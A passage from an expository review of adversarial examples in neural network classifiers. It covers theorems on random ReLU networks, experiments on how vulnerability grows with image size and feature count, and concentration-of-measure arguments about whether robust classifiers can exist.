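A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns averages of squares, and an average can differ greatly from a typical value. Suppose a network has ten hidden layers of one neuron each. The probability that all ten ReLUs are active is 1 in 1,024, and otherwise the gradient is exactly zero. The average squared entry is still 1/*d*, because the rare networks in which all ten are active have very large gradients. This wiring therefore leaves the average unchanged but makes almost every such network insensitive to its input. Bartlett and colleagues showed that wide layers prevent this. If all layers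 are wide enough, the length of the gradient stays, with high probability, between two positive bounds that depend only on the number of layers.

### Networks outside the theorems

Many current image classifiers have components that break at least one assumption. Residual connections copy a layer's input and add it to the output of a later layer. The copy has a fixed weight of 1, while He initialisation requires weights with a mean of zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues left residual networks out of their theorems for this reason, though they expected the principles to extend to these networks.

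A rough path count partly supports that expectation. In each residual block, a path follows either the copy or the random layers. If two paths diverge there, at least one passes through a random weight that the other does not, so the cross-terms still average to zero. However, the average squared gradient now grows with each block. If the random layers contribute as much as the copy, each block doubles it, so ten blocks multiply it by 1,024 and make the gradient 32 times larger. This factor does not depend on *d* as long as the picture first passes through an ordinary random layer. The $\sqrt{d}$ growth should therefore remain, but the size of the gradient now depends on the architecture. The scores grow by roughly the same factor, which should cancel most of the effect on the network's decisions.

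Averaging layers, which replace a block of values with its mean, also have fixed weights. These weights are smaller than He initialisation would make them, so the layers reduce the gradient. They are the clearest example of a standard component changing vulnerability at initialisation.

Transformers combine information from different parts of a picture through attention, using positive weights that the network computes from the picture and that add up to 1. Before training, these weights are often nearly equal, and attention then acts much like an averaging layer. A transformer could therefore depart from the square-root rule even at initialisation, although its residual connections let much of the signal bypass the attention layers.

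Normalisation layers also break the assumption of fixed random weights, because they rescale the signal by a mean and a spread computed from the data. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues contained such layers, so strictly the theorems do not cover even those networks. Later theorems on random networks do not fill these gaps, because the four main ones, which appeared between 2020 and 2022, all concern plain fully connected networks.

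### From the gradient to the decision

A decision's fragility depends on the margin as well as the gradient. Suppose the sign of a network's single output gives the category. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is then $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. If the $d$ input values have a typical size of 1, the picture has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$.

For random fully connected ReLU networks, this predicted distance does not depend on the depth or the widths. Biases normally start at zero, and without them the output equals the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its derivative:

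$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues used the fact that, at a given picture, the gradient of such a network is equally likely to point in any direction. The ratio $f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ is therefore $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine of the angle between the picture and a random direction. When *d* is large, this ratio is approximately standard normal. The predicted distance is below 0.67 half the time and below 2 about 95% of the time.

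A CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 55 in these units, so a change of 1.2% of its length is enough to change the decision in half of all cases. For a colour picture 256 pixels on a side, 0.15% is enough. This result shows more cleanly than Theorem 4 that vulnerability does not depend on the wiring, because it concerns the decision instead of the loss and the overall scale of the weights cancels.

The prediction is correct only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the whole step, even when the step crosses many linear pieces. Researchers have proved for increasingly general networks that the gradient changes too little to matter.

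### Proofs that a small step flips the sign

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks with random weights and fixed depth, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension $d$ grows, following the gradient in many tiny steps flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the input's Euclidean norm, up to logarithmic factors.

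The proof shows that the gradient cannot become small as the attacker moves the input. A short movement switches off only about $\log d$ of the strongly active neurons in each layer. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to far fewer still reaches every direction of the smaller space after losing most of its columns, so losing a few neurons cannot make the gradient small. An attacker who keeps following a gradient of at least constant length must soon change the output's sign.

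The result holds for any distribution of pictures, including those for which some other classifier would be robust. Daniely and Schacham consider those cases the important ones, because people recognise pictures without being fooled in this way. They conjectured that the result does not require the layers to narrow and that convolutional networks behave similarly.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the narrowing requirement for networks with one hidden layer, except for a small range of widths close to *d*. They also showed that one gradient step is enough to flip the output. If the activation function is smooth, the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ per unit of distance, so the network stays nearly linear until the step is comparable to the length of the picture, whereas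 the flip needs a step of only about 1.

In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues showed that few neurons switch during the step. A step of length 1 from a CIFAR-10 picture, in a direction chosen independently of the weights, switches about 0.6% of the hidden neurons. In a wide network, this changes the gradient by about 11% of its length. With 64 times as many input values, the change is about 4%, so the network is closer to linear over the step when the pictures are larger.

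The proof for ReLUs would also work if the attacker used one fixed direction for every picture. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, so half of the network's output is a linear function, whose gradient is the same at every input. An attacker who moves along this gradient can flip the sign of the network's output at almost any given input.

Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks. For each setting, they used 100 random points in each of 100 networks. With one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the sign of the output in every case once the input dimension and the width both exceeded 50. The required step size stayed roughly constant as either grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although deeper ones needed larger dimensions and widths before every attack succeeded.

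Bartlett and colleagues then proved the result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The layers may widen and narrow in any order, as long as the narrowest is at least as wide as a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The narrowest layer matters because later layers depend on the input only through that layer's few values. A single gradient step flips the sign of the output and leaves its magnitude at least as large as before.

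No network that a computer could hold would satisfy the condition on width as written, because the exponent of the logarithm in the proof is 240 times the number of hidden layers. The theorem therefore describes a limit as networks grow. The evidence that networks of ordinary size behave the same way comes from experiments such as those of Bubeck and colleagues, where a width of 50 was enough.

These results left open whether networks with a number of neurons exponential in *d* might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022) showed in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that they are not. Their theorem has no upper limit on width and covers almost any continuous, non-constant activation function whose slope grows no faster than a power of its input. It also applies to the Gaussian processes that random networks approach as their width goes to infinity.

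Montanari and Wu could drop the limit because they showed only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the picture. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's state depends on its weights only through their weighted sum of the input values. The part of the weights at right angles to the picture remains random and independent of that sum. This let them work out how the output after the step relates to the output before it. For networks with one hidden layer and an activation function of bounded slope, they also bounded the probability of failure. Part of that bound shrinks only as $d^{-1/4}$, so multiplying the number of input values, $d$, by 64 reduces that part by a factor of less than 3.

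For general activation functions, the result requires a condition on the size of the inputs. Suppose each hidden neuron outputs zero until its weighted sum exceeds 1. If the input values are all very small, every hidden neuron stays at zero, and a small perturbation changes nothing. A ReLU has no positive threshold, so rescaling the input and the perturbation together never changes the sign of the output.

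| Theorem | Hidden layers | Widths | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Less than exponential in *d*; for ReLU, also somewhat more than *d* | Smooth or ReLU | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One gradient step |
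| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed number | All grow with *d*, at any rate | Almost any continuous, non-constant function | One gradient step |

All four theorems keep the depth fixed while *d* grows.

### Very deep networks

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the output of a random ReLU network is nearly constant when the network has at least $d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same suitably large width. With probability at least 90%, the outputs for any two inputs of equal length differ by at most a small fraction, of order $\sqrt{\log d / d}$. The output then has the same sign for every input, so no perturbation can flip it.

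This happens because each random ReLU layer brings different inputs closer together in direction. If two inputs to a wide layer are at an angle $\theta$, the angle $\theta'$ between the corresponding outputs satisfies

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta.$$

Two inputs at right angles are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 29 degrees after ten and about 5 degrees after a hundred. The output neuron adds up the last layer's values with random weights, so it gives the two inputs different signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them at the last layer. That probability is 50% without hidden layers, 16% with ten and about 3% with a hundred. Networks therefore start tending to give every input the same sign at depths that people use in practice.

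Small angles shrink much more slowly. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a step of length 1 changes the input's direction by about one degree. By the same formula, each layer reduces this angle by only about 0.2%, and halving it takes about 520 layers. So random networks of ordinary depth can bring unrelated pictures together while keeping a picture and its adversarial example apart. The theorem requires 29 billion layers at $d = 3{,}072$.

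The path count works at any depth, so the average squared gradient of such a network is the same as that of a shallow one. Both results can be true because the angle formula has almost no effect on inputs that are extremely close together. The output can therefore still change steeply over tiny distances, but the total change stays small, and an attacker can achieve far less than the gradient would predict. The average squared gradient is independent of the wiring at any depth, but this fails for the decision once the network is deep enough.

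Montanari and Wu observed that this exception depends on the network giving every input the same sign. They call a network balanced if it gives each sign to a substantial share of the possible inputs. On a high-dimensional sphere, any two regions of substantial size lie close together, so a balanced network of any depth has adversarial examples near most points of the sphere. They consider it an open question whether a single gradient step would still find them, because the output of a random network becomes rougher as depth increases. The argument is about points spread evenly over a sphere, so it does not apply directly to photographs. But it suggests that extreme depth offers little protection to a useful classifier, because a useful classifier cannot give every picture the same label.

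## What happens to trained networks as images get larger

The theorems describe networks with random weights, which training changes, so only experiments can show whether vulnerability still grows as $\sqrt{d}$ in trained networks. Researchers have tested this by copying pixels, shrinking detailed photographs, limiting the directions in which an attacker can change the input, and adding features to records of network traffic. Vulnerability grew with the number of inputs in nearly all of these tests, but the rate depended heavily on the task and the training method.

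### Enlarging pictures by copying pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. The largest images have 64 times as many values as the originals but no new information. At each of the four sizes, they trained several convolutional networks, each with a different strength of adversarial training, including one with none. Every network had eight convolutional layers of 64 channels and the same number of parameters. On the larger images, the filters read pixels spaced 2, 4 or 8 apart, so each filter covered about the same part of the scene at every size.

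After standard training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, as the theorems predict for random weights. Vulnerability, the share of test images whose label the attack changed, rose with this norm. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at all four sizes, so worse classification does not explain the rise. The theory fits less well in some details. At 256 pixels, a given gradient norm corresponded to slightly less vulnerability than at smaller sizes, and the ratio of the $\ell_1$ to the $\ell_2$ norm did not grow exactly as $\sqrt{d}$.

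The attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step in an 8-bit file, so saving an altered picture in that format would undo the attack. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the trend than about the danger from attacks on stored images. A small budget does make the trend easier to see, because the share of flipped pictures has little room to grow once most have flipped.

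Stronger adversarial training flattened and finally removed this growth. Accuracy fell little until the growth had nearly gone. At that point, the perturbations used in training were limited to about 0.01% of the pixel range, or a fortieth of an 8-bit step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used ImageNet networks adversarially trained with a limit about 150 times larger.

Adversarially trained networks also reached nearly the same combinations of accuracy and vulnerability at all four image sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes a network behave as if it first shrank each enlarged image back to its original 32 pixels.

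Enlarging images by copying pixels is a useful test because it preserves the geometry of the data. If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by 0.2 per value on average, they still do after enlargement. A network could also average each block of copied pixels and apply the small-image classifier, which would keep its robustness. The growth in vulnerability must therefore come from the networks that training produced, not from a harder task.

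A single neuron shows how standard training can leave the growth in place. Suppose a neuron's input is a picture enlarged to 256 pixels, so that each original value is copied 64 times and each copy has its own weight. The 64 copies are equal in every training picture, so only the sum of their weights affects the output. Gradient descent then changes all 64 weights by the same amount at each step, so the random differences between them never shrink unless the training includes a penalty on large weights. An attacker can change each copy separately and exploit those differences, whose absolute values still add up to about $0.8\sqrt{d}$.

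This argument does not apply exactly to the convolutional networks in the experiment, because they reuse their filter weights across the image. But their standard training also included no images in which pixels within a block differed. Adversarial training did include such images, which may be why it removed the growth in vulnerability with image size.

Enlarging images by copying pixels is a weak test of what happens with larger photographs. Copied pixels are identical, so the network never trains on the small differences found between neighbouring pixels in a real photograph, and this may exaggerate the growth in vulnerability. A larger photograph also contains more detail, which could give the network several independent cues for recognising the subject or add faint patterns that a small perturbation easily erases. Copying pixels adds no detail, so the experiment cannot show which of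 these effects is larger.

### Training pictures and test pictures

Even without adversarial training, the average gradient norm on the training images fell steadily after about 50 epochs (passes through the data) and became the same for all four image sizes, but on the test images it rose and scaled as $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that networks tend to recover their initial gradient properties away from the training images.

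Part of this gap may reflect the network's confidence. Late in training, a network classifies most training images with such high confidence that their loss gradients nearly vanish, while the test images include confident mistakes, which have large loss gradients. Dividing the margin by the gradient of the score gap on both the training and test sets would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparison uses the loss gradient.

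Longer training also made the networks more vulnerable on test pictures. In the 256-pixel networks with little or no adversarial training, the test error kept falling throughout, but the test loss began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs, and vulnerability rose with it. The networks' growing confidence cannot fully explain this, because larger scores alone do not change which classifications an attacker can change. Stopping when the test loss was lowest gave a less vulnerable but less accurate network. Two networks with the same architecture and input size can therefore differ in vulnerability because one trained for longer.

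### Shrinking detailed pictures

To test images with real detail, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 broader ones and assembled about 80,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels. They then varied the size by shrinking these images instead of enlarging them. Vulnerability grew with image size much as it had on CIFAR-10.

Networks adversarially trained on full-size pictures reached much better combinations of accuracy and robustness than those adversarially trained on shrunken ones. Shrinking every picture before classifying it is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training at full size. Extra input values make a network more vulnerable after standard training, but they can evidently help a robust network if they carry information.

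The 2026 experiment with food photographs and synthetic images used three datasets: 15,000 food photographs (Food-30), 17,411 synthetic images (ResynthDB) and 4,500 photographs of the seeds of 15 vegetables (VegSeed). The experimenters also varied image size by shrinking each image, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, so *d* ran from 12,288 to 480,000.

The experimenters used four network architectures. MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth combined the CLIP image encoder with a small fully connected classifier. They compared four treatments for each architecture: standard training, adversarial training, and cleaning the image before classification with either JPEG compression or a denoising network. They trained one network for every combination of data set, image size, architecture and treatment, 192 in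 all.

The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed, to estimate the smallest perturbation that would change it. On Food-30, the mean squared change needed to flip the labels of 90% of correctly classified images fell with every increase in image size, for all 16 combinations of architecture and treatment. On ResynthDB, it fell in 46 of 48 cases.

The table gives this change for Food-30 in millionths of the squared pixel range, so 15.4 corresponds to a typical change of one 8-bit step per value.

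| Network | Standard, 64 pixels | Standard, 400 pixels | Fall | Adversarial, 64 pixels | Adversarial, 400 pixels | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 12.5 | 0.45 | 28 times | 47.1 | 3.33 | 14 times |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 1.72 | 7.8 times | 316 | 56.8 | 5.6 times |
| EfficientNet | 11.5 | 0.85 | 14 times | 39.0 | 2.89 | 13 times |
| CLIP | 3.99 | 0.61 | 6.5 times | 6.58 | 1.33 | 4.9 times |

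After standard training, a typical change of less than one 8-bit step was enough to fool the networks at every image size. As in the CIFAR-10 experiment, saving the altered images as ordinary image files could therefore weaken many of these attacks, because the pixel values would be rounded.

Under the square-root rule, sensitivity grows as $\sqrt{d}$. If margins stay the same, the required change per value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ and its square as $1/d$. The mean squared change should therefore fall 39-fold as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, because *d* rises 39-fold. Equivalently, the $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary should stay constant. A network that averaged the extra pixels away would show no fall in the mean squared change.

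On Food-30, thresholds fell by factors of about 5 to 28, all between these two extremes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network on this data set at all four sizes, and its threshold fell 5.6-fold. The total squared change it could withstand therefore grew about 7-fold, and the $\ell_2$ distance about 2.6-fold. Larger food photographs could be attacked with smaller changes per value, but the reduction was less than the rule predicts.

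On the synthetic images, two networks departed from the rule in the opposite direction after standard training. The threshold fell 92-fold for MobileNet and 132-fold for ResNet-50. The experimenters suggested that image size matters more when classification relies on weaker cues. Shrinking an image probably removes some of the fine traces that generators leave. A network for small images would then have to use coarser patterns, which take a larger perturbation to disguise. If so, the growth in vulnerability depends on both the number of extra pixels and what they contain.

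### Image size compared with architecture

After standard training on Food-30, image size changes the threshold more than architecture does. After adversarial training, which has the larger effect depends on the data set. The next table shows this with ratios calculated from the published thresholds.

| Data set | Fall from 64 to 400 pixels, ResNet-50 | Gap at 400 pixels, all four networks | Gap at 400 pixels, without CLIP |
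|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 5.6 times | 54 times | about 2 times |
| Food-30 | 5.6 times | 43 times | 20 times |
| ResynthDB | 235 times | 7 times | 7 times |

The architecture gap on VegSeed comes almost entirely from CLIP. CLIP's low robustness may have little to do with its architecture, because the experimenters kept its encoder frozen when they first trained the classifier on top. If they also kept it frozen during adversarial training, only the small classifier could change. CLIP's threshold on Food-30 improved by a factor of only about 2 at 400 pixels, which is consistent with this.

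Even without CLIP, the gap between networks on Food-30 is larger than the effect of image size on ResNet-50. The gap arises mainly because adversarial training helped some of the convolutional networks much more than others. At 400 pixels, it raised the threshold 33-fold for ResNet-50, 7-fold for MobileNet and 3-fold for EfficientNet. After standard training, the three networks' thresholds differed by less than a factor of 4.

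ResNet-50 had no such advantage on the synthetic images. After adversarial training, its threshold at 400 pixels was about the same as MobileNet's and a seventh of EfficientNet's. A general ranking of these architectures by robustness would therefore be misleading.

The experimenters summarised the effect of image size by taking the most robust network at each size. As images got larger, the threshold of the most robust network fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. On VegSeed, however, that network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes, so the 15-fold fall reflects a change of architecture as well as size. The 5.6-fold fall for ResNet-50 alone is a cleaner measure of the effect of size.

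### Other differences between the image sizes

Differences in accuracy between the networks could have changed the measured effect of size. Networks for smaller pictures were typically less accurate, and the threshold is measured only on pictures that a network classifies correctly. If a 64-pixel network succeeds mainly on clear, easy pictures, that will raise its threshold. Networks for larger pictures had an advantage under the smallest perturbations, because their higher initial accuracy could leave them with more correct answers even after the attack.

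The convolutional networks had learned their filters from ImageNet images, which were probably a different size from most of the images in the experiment. Fine-tuning may correct this mismatch in scale better at some image sizes than at others.

The CLIP encoder always received pictures resized to 224 pixels, so a change in its own input dimension cannot explain its 6.5-fold fall on Food-30 after standard training. The fall may come from the extra detail in larger photographs or from the resizing step. Resizing limits an attacker on a 64-pixel picture to smooth changes in the enlarged version, while an attacker on a 400-pixel picture can also make fine ones.

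Adversarial training may have been weaker for larger images. The training attack took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01, so if each step had a fixed $\ell_2$ length, as is usual for this attack, the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm could not exceed 2. The largest possible mean squared change would then be 39 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. Some of the fall after adversarial training could therefore reflect weaker training, although networks given standard training showed a fall too.

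All the thresholds come from one family of gradient attacks, and a better attack might lower some of them more than others. This matters most for the two cleaning treatments. JPEG compression rounds values, which can block the gradient, and the denoising network raised CLIP's threshold on Food-30 about 18-fold at 400 pixels, far more than adversarial training did. Only one network was trained for each combination, so it is also hard to know how much the thresholds would vary between training runs.

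Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but image size had a similar effect on them. From 64 to 400 pixels, the average targeted threshold for the most robust networks fell 7.5-fold on Food-30, 26-fold on VegSeed and 19-fold on ResynthDB. The extra squared change needed to force a particular label also shrank in absolute terms. The ratio of the targeted threshold to the untargeted one fell from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30 and from 3.8 to about 2.3 on VegSeed, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 on ResynthDB.

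### Limiting the attacker's directions

Resizing an image changes the data, the trained network and the attacker's options at once. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) varied only the attacker's options, by confining perturbations to a subspace, a restricted set of directions in the input space. With fewer directions, an attacker needed a larger perturbation budget to keep the same success rate. The increase was predictable and depended on the norm.

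The first-order rule gives a reason to expect this. A random subspace with *k* of the *d* dimensions captures about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's $\ell_2$ length. For the same network and images, an attacker confined to a quarter of the dimensions should therefore need about twice the $\ell_2$ budget of an unrestricted attacker to raise the loss by the same amount.

### Adding features to network traffic records

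Intrusion detection systems classify records of network traffic as benign or malicious. Each record lists features of a connection, such as its protocol, so the designer can choose the number of inputs. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested how this choice affects robustness. They ranked 123 features by how well each one distinguished the classes, then trained fully connected networks on the top 12, 30, 50, 75 or 100, or on all 123. They also varied depth, activation function and dropout (randomly disabling neurons during training), for a total of about 2,200 configurations.

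Attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features rose. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, however, networks with 12 features were more vulnerable than networks with 30. Beyond 30 features, vulnerability climbed as the researchers added the rest. They had rescaled the numerical features to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.3 allowed each of these to move by 0.3 standard deviations.

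elShehaby and Matrawy attributed the initial dip to the importance of the top 12 features, which accounted for about 95% of the total importance score. With so few inputs, any perturbation has to disturb the ones that matter most. It may also be that the next 18 features gave the network further evidence and so widened its margins. The F1 score, a measure of detection quality, rose from between 0.96 and 0.98 with 12 features to at least 0.995 with 30. Beyond 30, there was hardly any room for improvement, so further features gave the attacker more inputs to change and the network little in return.

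This pattern resembles the contrast between the two experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, where copied pixels brought no benefit but real detail helped adversarially trained networks. But in this study the least informative features always came last, so the effect of having more features is mixed with the effect of having worse ones. Adding features in random order would be a better test of dimension itself.

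Under all three attacks, average attack success was higher for networks with five hidden layers than for those with one. The theorems predict that depth has no effect on the average squared gradient before training, so this is some evidence that architecture affects vulnerability after training. However, layer width also varied, from 64 to 512 neurons, so the difference may not be due to depth alone. Dropout made little difference.

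Networks with ReLU were much harder to attack than networks with tanh or ELU, two smoother activation functions. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to hidden gradients, because a ReLU passes back a derivative of zero for negative inputs. All three of their attacks relied on the network's gradients, so part of the apparent robustness may be false.

The attacks would also be hard to carry out in practice. elShehaby and Matrawy gave the attacker full access to the network and direct control over the features. They acknowledged that real attackers rarely have such access and that traffic features depend on each other in ways that limit what an attacker can change.

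Based on these results, they recommended a network with one hidden layer, ReLU and about 30 features. At a budget of 0.5, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time without adversarial training. Attacks succeeded more than half the time against networks with four or five hidden layers and all 123 features, even though those networks also used ReLU and had undergone adversarial training. The comparison changed the number of features, the depth and the training method together, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from using fewer features.

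## Whether the geometry of the data makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Larger pictures are usually easier to attack, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute this to the weights of ordinary networks. In a group of theorems from 2018, the cause is instead the space in which the pictures lie. If those theorems applied to photographs, every possible classifier would have adversarial examples close to most of its inputs.

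Architecture would then be irrelevant for a different reason. The gradient theorem concerns random weights, so a network with other weights may still be robust. The geometric theorems make strong assumptions about the data but almost none about the classifier, so if the data meet those assumptions, no architecture, training method or set of weights could prevent adversarial examples.

### Concentration of measure

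On a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions, 55% of the surface lies in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it, compared with more than 99.9999% in 3,072 dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates each one is typically about 0.018 in size. Almost every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north.

The same is true of sets of any shape. Of all the sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it. Mathematicians call this an isoperimetric inequality. It follows that any set covering at least half of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to nearly every point. This is concentration of measure, and the concentration function expresses it as a number:

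$$\alpha(\epsilon) = \sup\{\,1 - \mu(A_\epsilon) : \mu(A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}.$$

Let $\mu(A)$ be the probability that a random point falls in the set $A$, and let $A_\epsilon$ contain every point within $\epsilon$ of $A$. The function $\alpha(\epsilon)$ gives the largest share of the space that can lie farther than $\epsilon$ from a set whose probability is at least 1/2. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, $\alpha(0.1)$ is less than one in a million.

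To apply this to a classifier, let $A$ be the set of inputs that it does not label "cat". If it labels at most half of the sphere "cat", less than a millionth of the sphere is farther than 0.1 from $A$. If images of cats are spread evenly over a tenth of the sphere, fewer than one in 100,000 of them is safe from a perturbation of length 0.1.

Two of the premises are easy to meet. The classifier has to label every input, and the class has to cover no more than half of the space, which at most one class can fail to do. The premise that the cats fill a substantial share of the space is harder to meet. If they all lay in one tiny patch, that patch could fit inside the safe millionth. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that the argument fails if natural images all lie near the centre of their region, far from any boundary.

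### Mistakes close to nearly every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied artificial data whose geometry is known exactly. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

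An attack still found mistakes when it moved each point only along its own sphere, which left the correct answer unchanged. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake it found was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. When the same kind of network had fewer than 100 input values, the attack found no mistakes.

Their theorem relates this distance to the error rate. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

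$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double the distance, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the distance to the nearest mistake in 60 trained networks of three architectures. One had two hidden layers of ReLUs, another had eight such layers and 29 million parameters, and the third had a single hidden layer whose neurons squared their inputs. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the limit. So on this data, architecture had almost no effect on the distance at a given error rate.

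Architecture did affect the error rate. After training on the same 50 million points as the ReLU network, the squaring network had no adversarial examples. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and the network makes no mistakes if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With only a million training points, more than half of the coefficients fell outside that range, but the estimated error rate was at most about $10^{-11}$. This is because the wrong coefficients average out for a random point, although an attacker can shift the point towards the axes where they do not.

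Adversarial examples are therefore avoidable on this data. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can change its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also obtains a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres, using a graph that links points whose distance is below a threshold.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any data with strong enough concentration. If a classifier gets a non-negligible share of such data wrong, most of the inputs it classifies correctly lie near a misclassified one. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, under suitable conditions on the data, an attacker can also find a nearby mistake in a reasonable time, which the earlier result does not guarantee.

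### Pixel values in a cube

A picture with *d* pixel values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, is a point in a *d*-dimensional cube. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result for such cubes that applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. They count as adversarial any small perturbation that changes the classifier's label, including one that makes the picture truly belong to another class.

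Let *U* be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of an even spread. If the classifier assigns the class no more than half of the cube, then with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi d \gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}$$

a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a mean squared change of $\gamma$ per value from another label. This is the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, after correcting an exponent that is twice as large in the published theorem.

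A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has $d = 12{,}288$ values. If $\gamma = 0.0001$, a typical change is 0.01 per value, or about two and a half steps in an 8-bit file. Then $d\gamma$ is 1.23, and $e^{-\pi d\gamma}/(2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma})$ is 0.021/6.97, or about 0.003. With *U* equal to 1, at least 99.7% of inputs are vulnerable or already misclassified.

A second theorem in the paper covers attackers who may change only a limited number of values. If the data are spread as evenly as before, changing 300 of the 12,288 values is enough to produce an adversarial example for at least 99.8% of inputs.

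The main bound depends on *d* and $\gamma$ only through $d\gamma$, the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation. It therefore allows $\gamma$, the mean squared change, to shrink as $1/d$, the same rate that the square-root rule gives when margins are constant. An experiment that varies only image size cannot distinguish the two explanations.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the theorem is much weaker. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the cube and a classifier answers "cat" whenever one particular value is below 0.5. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, an attacker can fool it only on the 2% of cats whose value lies within 0.01 of the threshold, however large *d* is. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples show their bound is nearly the best possible under this norm. So geometry alone does not guarantee adversarial examples in the cube at the small $\ell_\infty$ budgets that researchers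 normally test.

The assumption that *U* equals 1 is also extreme, because it means that the class fills the whole cube evenly. Its typical member would then look like random noise, and two such classes would be indistinguishable. If 15 separate classes each fill a fifteenth of the cube, *U* is 15 and the guarantee falls to about 95%. Photographs are spread much less evenly than this.

### How little of the cube photographs occupy

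Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable*, showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region of volume at most $Ce^{-ad}$, where $C$ is a constant and the rate $a$ depends on the attacker's budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised. Localisation alone is not sufficient, but Pal and colleagues proved that robust classifiers exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

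To measure localisation, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around all the pictures of a class. They aligned its sides with the principal components, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variation, and multiplied the side lengths to get a volume. They then calculated

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{d},$$

so that a box with a given $\lambda$ has volume $e^{-\lambda d}$. The table gives the average over the classes of each data set.

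| Data set | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed (vegetable seeds) | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 (dishes) | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
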